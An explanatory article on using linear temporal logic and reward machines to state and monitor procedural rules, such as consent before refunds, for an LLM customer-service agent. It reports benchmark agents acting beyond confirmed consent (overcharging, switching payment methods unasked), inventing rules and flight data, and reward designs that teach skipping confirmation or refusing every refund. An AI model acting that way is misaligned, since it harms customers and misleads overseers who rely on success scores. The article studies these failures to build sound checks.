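# Temporal logic and reward machines as ways to state rules for an AI agent's conduct

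## Sequences of behaviour, rules and rewards

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements about the order of events, such as "the doors never open while the train is moving". *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) describes how the best-known of these languages, linear temporal logic, was first used to specify and check computer programs and later spread to robotics. A reward machine is a newer device from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The machine tracks what has happened so far and lets the reward depend on that history.

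Temporal logic and reward machines are both used to state rules about a whole sequence of actions, such as "Get the customer's consent before issuing a refund." Someone who looks only at the refunded order in the shop's database cannot tell whether the agent followed that rule.

### The agent and its task

An agent is a program that acts in steps. At each step it is in some state and chooses an action, which leads to a new state. The example throughout is a customer-service agent for an online shop, built on a large language model. It can send the customer a message or call a tool, which is a function that reads or changes the shop's database. A trace is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one run, from the first message to the last.

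The example resembles the tasks in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test suite built around a retail shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent works under written rules. The retail rules require the agent to "list the action detail and obtain explicit user confirmation (yes) to proceed" before any consequential change to the database.

The standard model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In the version that Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, use, it has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. A run with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on is worth r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the agent's goal is to make the expected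 value of this sum as large as possible. What it learns is a policy: for every state, a probability for each action. (Companies also use "policy" for their written rules. Those are "the shop's rules" here, except in the names of some measurements further down.)

A conversation doesn't quite fit this model, because the agent doesn't know what the customer wants until the customer says so. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) therefore treats a τ-bench task as a partially observable MDP, whose hidden state contains the database and the customer's intentions. The plain MDP is enough for the points below.

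Rules about a trace use atomic propositions, which are basic statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the agent issues a refund now", "the customer confirms now" and "the agent sends a receipt now". In the definition by Toro Icarte and colleagues, the labelling function takes one transition (the old state, the action and the new state) and returns the set of propositions that are true of it. For tool-calling agents, *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) builds its propositions from the session state, the record of the current action and a parameter such as a numeric bound, which would allow "the agent issues a refund of more than 100 dollars". The tool call shows directly whether that proposition is true. Whether the customer has confirmed is harder to establish, because a person or program has to interpret free text and may get it wrong.

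### Two runs that end alike

A reward is Markovian when it depends only on the latest transition. An outcome reward depends only on the final result of a run. Both are common, but the consent rule is hard to express with either.

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a delivered order. The agent can issue the refund at once, or it can ask for confirmation, hear "yes", and then issue it. The outcome reward is 1 when the database shows the correct refund, and the run then ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, refunding at once is worth 1. Asking first earns 0 on the first step and 1 on the second, so it is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and training therefore favours refunding without confirmation.

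A discount factor of 0.9 shrinks later rewards sharply, and it makes the arithmetic easy. With a factor of 1, the two runs earn the same total reward, so the agent has no reward-based reason to ask or to skip asking.

One might try to repair this with a small bonus, b, for asking. Take the state to be the contents of the database. Asking does not change the database, so every question is the same transition, and a Markovian reward must pay the bonus for every one of them. An agent that asks n times and then refunds collects

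b(1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) + 0.9ⁿ = 10b + (1 − 10b) × 0.9ⁿ.

Asking one question gives a higher total than asking none only if b exceeds 0.1. But then 1 − 10b is negative, so the total keeps rising with n. Any bonus large enough to make the agent ask once also makes asking forever and never paying out its best strategy.

The reward function has no memory of whether the customer has confirmed. If the state records this, a penalty of more than 0.1 for refunding without confirmation makes asking first the better choice. So whether a reward counts as Markovian depends on what the state includes, and reward machines make use of this. A language-model agent usually has the whole conversation in its input, so its policy can already distinguish the two runs, and only the reward function needs the added memory.

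*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) traces research on rewards that depend on the history back to Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) examines the limits of Markovian rewards, which do not depend on the history. It proves that, for each of three ways of stating what a task demands, some environments have tasks that no Markovian reward can express.

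This matters because people often train agents on outcomes alone. The τ-bench reward is 1 if the final database matches the one correct end state and the agent's messages contain certain required facts, and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can break the rules by issuing a return without explicit confirmation and still score 1. They accept this because the check is fast and objective, and because the tasks were hard enough for the models of 2024.

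*MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) then used such a reward for training. The researchers took 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench and dropped the requirement about the content of messages, because they found that it got in the way of learning to use the tools. They see it as a strength that the reward ignores the path the agent takes, and there is a case for this view. Customers phrase things in many ways, good conversations differ, and rewarding particular intermediate steps encourages the agent to perform them just to earn the reward.

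Their training method has no discount factor in its objective, so the preference for the shortcut does not arise in the form described above. But the method still does not distinguish runs that ask for confirmation from runs that skip it. It samples a group of runs for each task and scores every run by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If three of eight runs ask and then refund correctly, three refund correctly without asking, and two fail, the average reward is 0.75 and all six successful runs score about +0.58. Training then reinforces the unconfirmed refund as strongly as the confirmed one. The score also does not single out any step within a run, because, as *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) points out, an outcome-only reward gives every turn the same credit.

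The confirmation question exists for customers who would answer "wait, how much?" or "no, to the other card". Skipping it may harm nobody in a training task where the customer wanted the refund anyway. But an agent trained on tasks where the request always turns out to be good enough learns to skip the question, and it then does so with customers who would have objected.

### Three rules

Three rules for the refund agent will serve as test cases.

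1. The confirmation rule: the agent issues no refund before the customer has confirmed it.
2. The receipt rule: a receipt follows every refund.
3. The deception rule: the agent never deceives the customer.

The confirmation rule constrains what must come earlier, and the receipt rule constrains what must come later. The receipt rule is an example of the response pattern, in which one event is always eventually followed by another. Sogokon and colleagues describe this as a very common kind of specification. The deception rule looks the simplest because it is a plain "never", but nobody has yet said which atomic proposition belongs after the "never".

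Many of the rules companies ask for are about procedure. *PolicyGuard* (2026) classifies about two thirds of the requirements in the airline part of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, as procedural. They cover consent, look-ups that have to come first, summaries for the customer, and the order of steps.

### How often success hides a violation

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how much an outcome reward misses. They call a run a "corrupt success" when the agent reaches the correct end state and breaks a requirement on the way. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, looks at each run along four axes:

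- Utility: whether the agent completed the task, by the benchmark's own criterion.
- Efficiency: what the run cost in turns, time, tokens and tool calls.
- Interaction quality: among other things, whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered the customer's questions.
- Procedural integrity: whether the agent's actions followed the rules, and whether its statements matched the rules, the data and its own actions.

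They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, four times per task, with GPT-4.1 as the customer. GPT-5 also acted as judge, using the rules, the expected solution and the full transcript. A success counted only if it passed six yes-or-no checks, four on integrity and two on interaction quality. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar quantity, the safe success rate, as the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly while satisfying a formal safety property.

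| Model | Domain | Success rate | Success rate after the six checks | Share of successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% |

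The last column is the drop divided by the original success rate. The checks also change the ranking in retail, where Mistral beats Kimi on raw success but falls behind it once the checks are applied. Consistency falls the most. GPT-5 solved 58% of the retail tasks in all four attempts, but only 24% in all four without a violation.

It is unclear how far a language model can be trusted as a judge, particularly when it grades its own runs. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain by hand and agreed with the judge on 94 to 95% of them. This is good evidence that the judge was mostly right about the runs it flagged, but little evidence about how many violations it missed. There may be a fair number. In *ContractEval*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) planted structural errors in procedures and found that language-model judges missed many of them, even with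 the trace available.

Other features of the study also raise the figure. The checks disqualify a run for a slightly wrong statement about baggage just as they do for an unauthorised charge. In a few runs, the simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message as the "yes", so the agent had no chance to act. The 27 to 78% is best read as the share of successes with at least one fault of any size, for three models that newer ones have since overtaken.

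Some of the faults are serious. In one Mistral run, the customer agreed to pay a 69-dollar difference for a better cabin, but the agent charged 209 dollars. The run still scored 1 because the final database matched the expected state. In two Kimi runs, the customer chose a travel certificate for the refund, the booking system rejected it, and the agent switched to a gift card without asking again. A confirmation rule that checks only whether the customer said yes before the agent acted would pass all three runs. The proposition "the customer has confirmed" has to include the amount and the payment method.

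The models also failed in different ways. In the airline cases, GPT-5's most common errors (35%) were in "policy compliance", such as offering compensation that the rules did not allow or handing customers to human staff needlessly. Kimi most often misstated the rules (48%), in one case inventing a 48-hour window for free cancellation. Mistral most often gave false data (28%), including the number and price of a flight it had never searched for.

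For temporal rules, the important division within the integrity axis is between policy compliance and the other three checks. Policy compliance concerns what the agent did, including whether it carried out required checks before acting, so the confirmation rule belongs there. The other three compare what the agent told the customer with the rules (policy faithfulness), the retrieved data (data faithfulness), or the agent's actual tool calls (execution consistency). Outside the integrity axis, utility concerns the end state, efficiency mostly involves counting, and interaction quality covers both respect for the customer's wishes and whether the customer got an answer.

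Together, the three checks on statements account for 54% of GPT-5's errors in the airline cases, 67% of Kimi's and 69% of Mistral's. The division is slightly imprecise, since execution consistency also covers promises that the agent simply failed to carry out. A false statement also need not be deceptive, and many of Mistral's came from bad arithmetic. Even so, more than half of each model's errors are closer to the deception rule, where specifying an order of events helps least. *From Outcomes to Procedures*, a Nordic APIs conference abstract that reports the same 27 to 78% range, similarly separates constraints on the order of events from constraints on which statements need support from retrieved data.

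The newer *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested agents on business software under explicit prohibitions, and 91.2% of 2,640 trials passed every check for forbidden actions, forbidden arguments and changes to protected data. Most failures came from work the agent left undone or did wrongly, and only 232 trials broke a prohibition. This result looks much more reassuring than that of Cao and colleagues, but the two figures do not contradict each other because the tasks and models differ. The prohibitions cover only tool calls and database contents, so an agent could obey all of them and still misinform the customer about what it had done.

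## Stating a rule in linear temporal logic

The confirmation rule depends on the word "before", and the receipt rule on "follows". Linear temporal logic, or LTL, gives such words an exact meaning. Computer scientists first needed it for programs that never stop. In the 1970s they usually called a program correct if it turned its inputs into the right final output. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, objected that this definition leaves out operating systems, which don't normally halt. Their correctness depends on how they behave while running, such as whether they eventually grant every request.

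Pnueli borrowed two operators from tense logic, which philosophers had developed to study phrases like "it will be that". Gp means that p is true now and at every later step, and Fp means that p is true now or at some later step. Together they give G(p → Fq), which means that whenever p is true, q is true then or later.

### The operators

The modern language adds "next" and "until" to Pnueli's pair. Here φ and ψ stand for any formulas.

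| Formula | Name | True at a step when |
|---|---|---|
| Xφ | next | a next step exists and φ is true there |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every step before that |
| Fφ | eventually | φ is true now or later |
| Gφ | always | φ is true now and at every later step |
| φ W ψ | weak until | φ U ψ is true, or Gφ is true |

X and U are the only basic temporal operators. The grammar is φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | Xφ | φ U φ, where p is an atomic proposition, ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The other operators are shorthand. Fφ means "true U φ", Gφ means ¬F¬φ, and φ → ψ ("if φ, then ψ") is true whenever φ is false or ψ is true. Many authors write ○, ◇ and □ for X, F and G. A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at step 0, the trace's first step.

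Standard LTL describes infinite traces. Refund conversations end, so the natural choice is LTLf, the version for finite traces, which De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) analyse in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. LTLf has the same grammar, but "later" means "later and no further than the last step".

Over finite traces, Xφ is false at the last step whatever φ is, because no next step exists. Authors therefore add a weak next, written N here, which is true at the last step and otherwise works like X. Some familiar formulas also change their meaning. Over infinite traces, GFp means that p happens infinitely often, so one might use it for "the agent keeps checking in with the customer". Over finite traces, GFp is true exactly when p is true at the last step, because "eventually p" has to hold there too and no later steps remain. An agent could ignore the customer for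 an hour, check in once as it closes the conversation, and satisfy the formula. The response pattern G(p → Fq) keeps its ordinary meaning, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out.

### The two refund rules as formulas

With *refund*, *confirm* and *receipt* as short names for the three atomic propositions about the refund agent, the rules become

- confirmation rule: ¬refund W confirm
- receipt rule: G(refund → F receipt)

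The confirmation rule needs the weak until. With the ordinary until, ¬refund U confirm is true only if the customer eventually confirms, so the agent would break the rule whenever a customer changed their mind.

The two short runs below have a column for each formula, showing its value at each step. The columns are easiest to fill in from the bottom up, because a formula's value at a step depends only on what happens at that step and on the formula's value at the next one.

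The compliant run:

| Step | Event | ¬refund W confirm | F receipt | refund → F receipt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | customer asks for a refund | true | true | true |
| 1 | agent states the amount and asks | true | true | true |
| 2 | customer confirms | true | true | true |
| 3 | agent issues the refund | false | true | true |
| 4 | agent sends the receipt | true | true | true |

The formula is false at step 3 because the steps from there on include a refund but no confirmation. This does not violate the rule, which applies from step 0, where the formula is true. The receipt rule also holds, because the last column is true at every step.

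The non-compliant run:

| Step | Event | ¬refund W confirm | F receipt | refund → F receipt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | customer asks for a refund | false | false | true |
| 1 | agent issues the refund | false | false | false |
| 2 | customer says "yes, that's right" | true | false | true |
| 3 | agent closes the conversation | true | false | true |

The confirmation comes one step too late, so the confirmation formula is false at step 1 and therefore at step 0. The single "false" at step 1 in the last column makes the receipt rule fail.

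Both formulas are looser than the English. Once the customer has confirmed anything, ¬refund W confirm permits any number of refunds. A stricter version starts the rule afresh after each refund:

(¬refund W confirm) ∧ G(refund → N(¬refund W confirm)).

The formula needs the weak next because, with X in its place, a run that ended on a proper refund would count as a violation. The receipt formula has a similar gap, since one receipt at the end satisfies it even after ten refunds. The weak until places no condition on the step at which the confirmation happens, so if the labelling function treats a whole exchange as one step, the formula allows a refund issued just before the customer's "yes".

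### From a formula to an automaton

A program can check a trace by reading it forwards with a finite automaton instead of working backwards from the end. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) summarises the standard results that LTLf formulas translate into deterministic finite automata, while LTL formulas need Büchi automata, which read infinite traces and accept those that take the automaton to an accepting state infinitely often.

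The translation rests on splitting a formula into a part about now and a part about the next step. For the weak until, the split is

φ W ψ = ψ ∨ (φ ∧ N(φ W ψ)),

where ∨ means "or". So ¬refund W confirm is true now if the customer confirms now, or if the agent issues no refund now and the same formula is true from the next step on. That leaves three possibilities after each step. If the customer confirms, nothing remains to check. If the agent refunds without a confirmation, nothing can save the run. If neither happens, the original formula still has to hold for the rest of the trace. Each possibility is a state of the automaton. The table gives the state that follows each kind of event, and it assumes that every step contains at most one of the two.

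| Current state | Neither event | Refund | Confirmation | Accepts if the trace ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (start) | Waiting | Violated | Cleared | yes |
| Cleared | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared | yes |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | no |

The compliant run passes through Waiting, Waiting, Cleared, Cleared and Cleared. The other run reaches Violated at step 1 and stays there. The stricter rule, which requires a fresh confirmation for each refund, changes only one entry, so that a refund in Cleared leads back to Waiting. The receipt rule needs two states: Settled, which is accepting, and Receipt Due, which is not. A refund leads from Settled to Receipt Due, and a receipt leads back to Settled.

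De Giacomo and Vardi prove that the method works for every formula, using pieces of the formula as states. According to *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023), the number of states in a deterministic automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The automata for company rules like the refund rule are small individually, but merging them can multiply the number of states. Twenty rules with three states each can give up to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combined states. A program that only has to check a run can avoid this by running the twenty small automata side by side.

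### Verdicts on an unfinished run

A shop would like to know about a violation before the conversation ends. A monitor is a program that follows a running trace and reports on each rule after every step. If it can report only true, false or inconclusive, the receipt rule stays inconclusive forever over infinite traces, because a later receipt can always make up for a missing one and a later refund can always require another receipt. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, call this outcome "quite ugly" and split the inconclusive verdict in two. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, apply the resulting four verdicts to business processes, where every trace is expected to end.

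The automaton supplies the verdict. The monitor checks whether the current state accepts, and whether any future events could lead to a state of the opposite kind:

- Satisfied for good: the state accepts, and so does every state reachable from it.
- Satisfied so far: the state accepts, but a non-accepting state is reachable.
- Violated so far: the state does not accept, but an accepting state is reachable.
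- Violated for good: neither this state nor any state reachable from it accepts.

On the compliant run, the monitor gives these reports:

| Step | Event | Confirmation rule | Receipt rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | customer asks | satisfied so far | satisfied so far |
| 1 | agent asks back | satisfied so far | satisfied so far |
| 2 | customer confirms | satisfied for good | satisfied so far |
| 3 | agent refunds | satisfied for good | violated so far |
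| 4 | agent sends the receipt | satisfied for good | satisfied so far |

On the other run, the confirmation rule is violated for good at step 1, two steps before the conversation closes. The stricter version of the rule is never "satisfied for good", because the agent could always issue another refund.

"Violated so far" means that something the rule requires has not happened yet. This becomes a real violation only when the trace ends, so someone has to decide when that happens. If the shop's system emails receipts overnight but the trace stops when the chat window closes, the monitor will wrongly report violations.

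De Giacomo and colleagues also let the verdict on one rule activate another, such as a duty to reverse the payment once an unconfirmed refund has gone out. In *Live LTL Progress Tracking*, Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026) label every part of a formula as true, false or open at every step, which helps to locate the unmet part of a long rule. However, a formula is sometimes labelled open when its truth is already settled. Their method leaves a contradiction such as (F receipt) ∧ ¬(F receipt) open until F receipt is labelled true or false, whereas a monitor with the four verdicts above would mark it as permanently violated from the start.

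### Safety and liveness

The two refund rules got different kinds of verdict because they belong to different classes. The modern definitions of these classes apply to infinite traces and go back to Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider, who formally defined liveness in 1985. A finite beginning of a trace is called a bad prefix if no continuation can make the rule true.

A rule is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix. The confirmation rule is one, because any trace that violates it contains an unconfirmed refund, and nothing later can undo the violation. A rule is a liveness property if it has no bad prefixes, so every finite beginning can be continued in a way that satisfies the rule. The receipt rule is one, because the agent can always send the receipt later.

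The ordinary until formula ¬refund U confirm is equivalent to (¬refund W confirm) ∧ F confirm, the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of infinite traces can be expressed as such a conjunction.

Sometimes a formula's syntax shows its class. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, treat a formula as a safety objective if it contains no until once it is rewritten so that negations apply only to atomic propositions. The receipt rule fails this test because F receipt is short for "true U receipt". The weak until passes because it can be rewritten using release, an operator the test allows. The test is conservative, so some formulas that fail it because they contain an until are still safety properties.

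Whether a rule is a "safety" property here does not depend on how much harm a violation does. "The agent never uses an exclamation mark" is a safety property, while "the agent eventually passes a suicidal customer to a human" is not. Sogokon and colleagues likewise warn that safety-critical requirements in industry also include reaching a target state and meeting deadlines.

The distinction matters because a component that only blocks actions can stop a forbidden refund but cannot make the agent send a receipt. Rule-writers can often get around this with a deadline, such as "a receipt follows every refund within two steps", or G(refund → (receipt ∨ X receipt ∨ XX receipt)). A refund step without a receipt, followed by two more steps without one, is a bad prefix for this rule. Rule-writers can also forbid the agent to close the conversation while a receipt is outstanding, G(refund → (¬close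 W receipt)). That is a safety property too, though an agent could satisfy it by never closing the conversation.

The contrast is weaker over finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi say the word "liveness" is not fully appropriate there, since every property is either satisfied or violated by the end of the trace. But a monitor still can't determine that the receipt never came until the trace ends.

### Rules that hold because nothing happened

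An agent that refuses every refund satisfies the receipt rule. The formula refund → F receipt is true at any step without a refund, so if no refund ever happens, it is true at every step. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. The same agent also satisfies the confirmation rule, even though it fails every customer who is owed a refund.

Vacuous runs can make compliance figures misleading. Suppose a shop checks 100 conversations, 10 of which contain a refund, and the agent forgets the receipt in 5 of those 10. The receipt rule holds in 95% of all conversations, even though the agent broke it in half of the conversations that had a refund. A fairer figure counts only the traces in which the "if" part came true at least once.

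Counting this way corrects the figure but gives the agent no reason to issue refunds. To give it one, the shop needs a rule that requires action, such as G(valid_request → F refund), where *valid_request* is true when a customer asks for a refund that the shop's rules allow. Most of the failures in CRM-Agent-Bench involved no forbidden action, which suggests that rules requiring action deserve as much attention as prohibitions.

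A rule can also become vacuous in a less obvious way, through an assumption about the agent's environment. Consider the rule "if the payment system is always available, then the agent always answers refund requests", written with a G on each side of the arrow. A one-second outage makes the "if" part false for the whole trace, so the agent can ignore every refund request for the rest of the run without breaking the rule. Putting the whole conditional inside a single G avoids this, because the condition then applies at each step separately.

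### What plain LTL leaves out

Suppose a customer returns several items and confirms three refunds at once. The stricter confirmation rule rejects the second refund, because it requires a new confirmation after the first. The shop wants the number of refunds so far never to exceed the number of confirmations so far. No LTLf formula can express this without a fixed upper limit on the difference between the two counts, because a finite automaton has only finitely many states in which to store that difference. LTLf cannot even express that a trace has an even number of steps, as De Giacomo and Vardi note, although a two-state automaton can check this.

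Amounts are a more common problem, as in the Mistral run where the agent charged more than the customer had agreed to pay. To catch this in plain LTL, one would need separate propositions for every possible amount, which means 100,000 propositions for confirmations alone if amounts run up to 1,000 dollars in cents. First-order temporal logic instead allows variables and the quantifier ∀, "for every":

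∀o ∀a (¬refund(o, a) W confirm(o, a)).

For every order o and amount a, the agent does not issue a refund of a on o before the customer has confirmed that exact amount for that order. A receipt rule with the same variables would prevent one receipt from covering ten refunds.

Temporal logics with arithmetic also allow sums and comparisons, so G(refunds ≤ confirmations) and G(total_refunded ≤ total_paid) both become formulas. This extra expressive power makes it harder to check whether a set of rules is consistent, meaning that at least one trace satisfies them all. A program can always determine this for LTLf, and De Giacomo and Vardi show that the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the rules. For full first-order temporal logic, no algorithm can check consistency in every case. Checking one recorded conversation remains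 feasible, since it contains only finitely many orders and amounts.

Engineers often choose a simpler approach and put the arithmetic in the labelling function. The function keeps a running total and makes a proposition *overpaid* true when the total exceeds what the customer paid, so the rule becomes G¬overpaid. This works well for monitoring, but the substance of the rule is then in program code, where the methods for analysing formulas don't apply.

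Plain LTL also cannot express how much time passes between events. Pnueli deliberately set aside the question of whether a system responds within 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds. Metric temporal logic and signal temporal logic add time limits to the operators, so that G(refund → F[0, 24h] receipt) requires a receipt within 24 hours after each refund. Signal temporal logic also handles quantities that change continuously. Sogokon and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that must always keep a minimum distance from an obstacle.

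Finally, a formula in plain LTL is either true or false, so a refund one cent over the limit counts the same as one that empties the shop's account. Signal temporal logic can give a margin instead. If the limit is 100 dollars and the agent issues refunds of 40, 95 and 130, the margins are 60, 5 and −30, and "always" takes the smallest, −30. Adalat and Belardinelli use a version of LTLf in which propositions and formulas have values between 0 and 1, because a reward that arrives only once a formula is completely true gives a learning agent little guidance. "Always" takes the minimum there too, so both methods measure the worst moment of a run and ignore how often it recurs. In the signal temporal logic example, one refund of 130 dollars and fifty of them both score −30. A shop that cares how often the agent exceeds the limit has to count the violations as well.

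## Reward machines

A monitor for the confirmation rule reports a verdict after each step, but a learning agent needs a numerical reward. A reward machine moves between states like the automata above and also outputs a reward at every step.

Toro Icarte and colleagues define a reward machine by five parts:

- U, a finite set of states
- u₀, the state in which the machine starts
- F, a set of terminal states, in which the machine stops (F is empty for tasks that never end)
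- δᵤ, the transition function, which takes the current state and the set of propositions true at this step, and returns the next state
- δᵣ, the reward output, which takes the current state and returns a reward function for the environment

The agent can therefore face one reward function early in a run and another later. The refund example needs only what Toro Icarte and colleagues call a simple reward machine, in which δᵣ returns a plain number that depends on the current state and the true propositions.

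The machine for "no refund before confirmation" has two ordinary states, Waiting and Cleared, and a terminal state, Done. Here *refund* means the refund the customer is owed, and p is the penalty for a violation.

| Current state | True at this step | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (start) | neither | Waiting | 0 |
| Waiting | *confirm* only | Cleared | 0 |
| Waiting | *refund*, with or without *confirm* | Done | 1 − p |
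| Cleared | no *refund* | Cleared | 0 |
| Cleared | *refund* | Done | 1 |

One step consists of the agent's action and the customer's reply to it. If refund and confirm are both true while the machine is in Waiting, the agent issued the refund before it could read the customer's "yes", so the machine applies the penalty. The formula ¬refund W confirm would allow this.

### Making the reward Markovian again

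An agent that sees only the shop's database still faces a reward that depends on history, because the same refund earns 1 or 1 − p. Toro Icarte and colleagues solve this by treating each pair ⟨s, u⟩, made of an environment state and a machine state, as one state of a larger MDP. This is the product construction. With L for the labelling function, its transition probabilities are

p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

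The environment behaves as before, and what happens in it determines the machine's next state. The reward now depends only on the latest transition between pairs of environment state and machine state, so it is Markovian. Any policy earns the same expected return in this larger MDP as in the original task with the machine attached, so ordinary learning algorithms apply and keep their guarantees. However, the state space grows to include up to |U| copies of each environment state, where |U| is the number of machine states.

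In the refund example, the single database state "not yet refunded" becomes two states, one paired with Waiting and one with Cleared. In Cleared, refunding is worth 1 and asking again is worth 0.9, so the agent has no reason to repeat the question. With the flat bonus for asking, the best strategy was to keep asking forever. In Waiting, refunding at once is worth 1 − p and asking first is worth 0.9, so asking first is better when the penalty p is above 0.1.

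### A penalty sets a price

The threshold is what the agent gains by skipping the question. In this example the gain is one saved step. Other circumstances change it:

- If the customer needs three steps to confirm, asking first is worth 0.9³ = 0.729, and the penalty has to exceed 0.271.
- If one customer in five closes the chat when asked, asking first is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the threshold is 0.28.
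- If the refund earns 5 instead of 1, the threshold is 0.5.

So a penalty of 0.2 would teach the agent to ask in a test with quick, patient customers and to stop asking once it trains with slower ones. The machine subtracts reward for a violation but doesn't forbid it, so an agent that maximises reward will break the rule whenever the shortcut is worth more than the penalty.

If there is no discounting and customers always answer, any positive penalty makes asking first the better policy, but training may need a larger penalty to push the agent toward it. In the earlier group of eight runs, scored by Zhao and colleagues' method, a penalty of 0.1 gives the unconfirmed refunds a score of about +0.45 and the confirmed ones about +0.70. Training therefore still reinforces the violation, though less strongly. The unconfirmed refunds fall below the group's average only when the penalty exceeds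 0.4. Once the agent no longer fails any runs, that threshold drops to zero.

In the idealised example, any penalty p above 1 makes the unconfirmed refund worse than doing nothing. But a very large penalty can cause problems when the labelling function makes mistakes. Suppose it misses 5% of genuine confirmations, and the agent sees only the conversation and not the machine's state. Asking properly is then worth 0.9 × (1 − 0.05p), which is negative for any p above 20, so the agent's best policy is to refund nobody.

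Another option is to take away future rewards. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' main example, a robot delivers coffee in an office full of decorations, and breaking a decoration ends the run with no reward. Adalat and Belardinelli apply a similar idea to runs that continue after a violation. Once the agent violates a safety formula, their monitor gives a fixed reward of zero or less at every later step and blocks the rewards from all other formulas. The agent's loss therefore grows with the rewards it could still have earned, unlike a fixed penalty p. But if the fixed reward is zero, an agent that has already collected all its rewards loses nothing by breaking the rule. Violations after the first also bring no additional penalty.

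### Using the machine to learn faster

Someone has to program the reward function anyway, so Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that the agent may as well see how it works. Their baseline doesn't use this information. It runs Q-learning on the product, keeping an estimate q(s, u, a) of the return from each action a in each pair of states (s, u). After a step with reward r, it moves the estimate towards r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′), where the maximum is over the next actions a′.

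The first improvement uses counterfactual experiences. After every real step, the learner computes what the machine would have done from each of its other states and updates its estimates for those states too. Suppose the agent refunds at once while the machine is in Waiting. The learner finds that a refund in Waiting earns 1 − p and, by replaying the same step from Cleared, that a refund there earns 1. Because the machine's state never affects what the environment does next, tabular Q-learning with this method still converges to an optimal policy, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

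The replay works only if the same environment state can occur with more than one machine state. A language-model agent's state is usually the whole transcript, and a transcript without a "yes" never occurs with Cleared, so the replayed step would describe an impossible situation. The learning algorithm must also be able to learn from experience that its current policy did not produce.

In task decomposition, the agent learns one small policy for each of the machine's transitions, such as getting from Waiting to Cleared, and a higher-level policy picks which transition to attempt next. The agent often learns quickly this way, but it can settle on a worse solution because each small policy is trained to finish its own part as fast as possible. For example, the coffee robot goes to the nearest coffee machine even when another one is closer to the office.

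The third technique is automatic reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards without changing which policies are optimal. The method treats the machine as a small MDP in which the agent can choose every event, and computes the value v(u) of each machine state. It then sets Φ(u) to −v(u), or to 0 for terminal states, and adds γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) to the reward for each step from u to u′.

If p = 0.5, v is 0.9 for Waiting and 1 for Cleared. Staying in Waiting gets an extra 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 per step, and staying in Cleared gets an extra 0.1. An unconfirmed refund also gets an extra 0.9, but this doesn't favor it over asking first, because the additions along any finished run sum to 0.9 after discounting. Refunding at once rises from 0.5 to 1.4 and asking first rises from 0.9 to 1.8, so the gap is still 0.4. Waiting forever adds up to 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9, so the agent has no incentive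 to stall. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out the same oddity in the coffee task, where the shaped reward is positive when the robot breaks a decoration. The theory behind shaping requires all terminal states to have the same potential Φ, so the designer cannot give the bad ones a lower potential.

### The original experiments

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested these methods on small grid worlds and simulated physics. The first grid was the office, with four tasks such as delivering coffee and mail without breaking decorations. Over 60 trials, counterfactual experiences quickly led to optimal behaviour in all four tasks. Decomposition learned faster at first but settled on inferior policies. The second grid resembled the game Minecraft and had ten crafting tasks with long chains of steps. They called plain Q-learning on the product "hopeless" there.

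The next environment was a box of moving coloured balls, which the agent had to touch in a given order. Learning from counterfactual experiences again did best. Reward shaping had helped that method and plain Q-learning in the grids, but here it lowered the performance of every method when the agent learned all ten tasks together.

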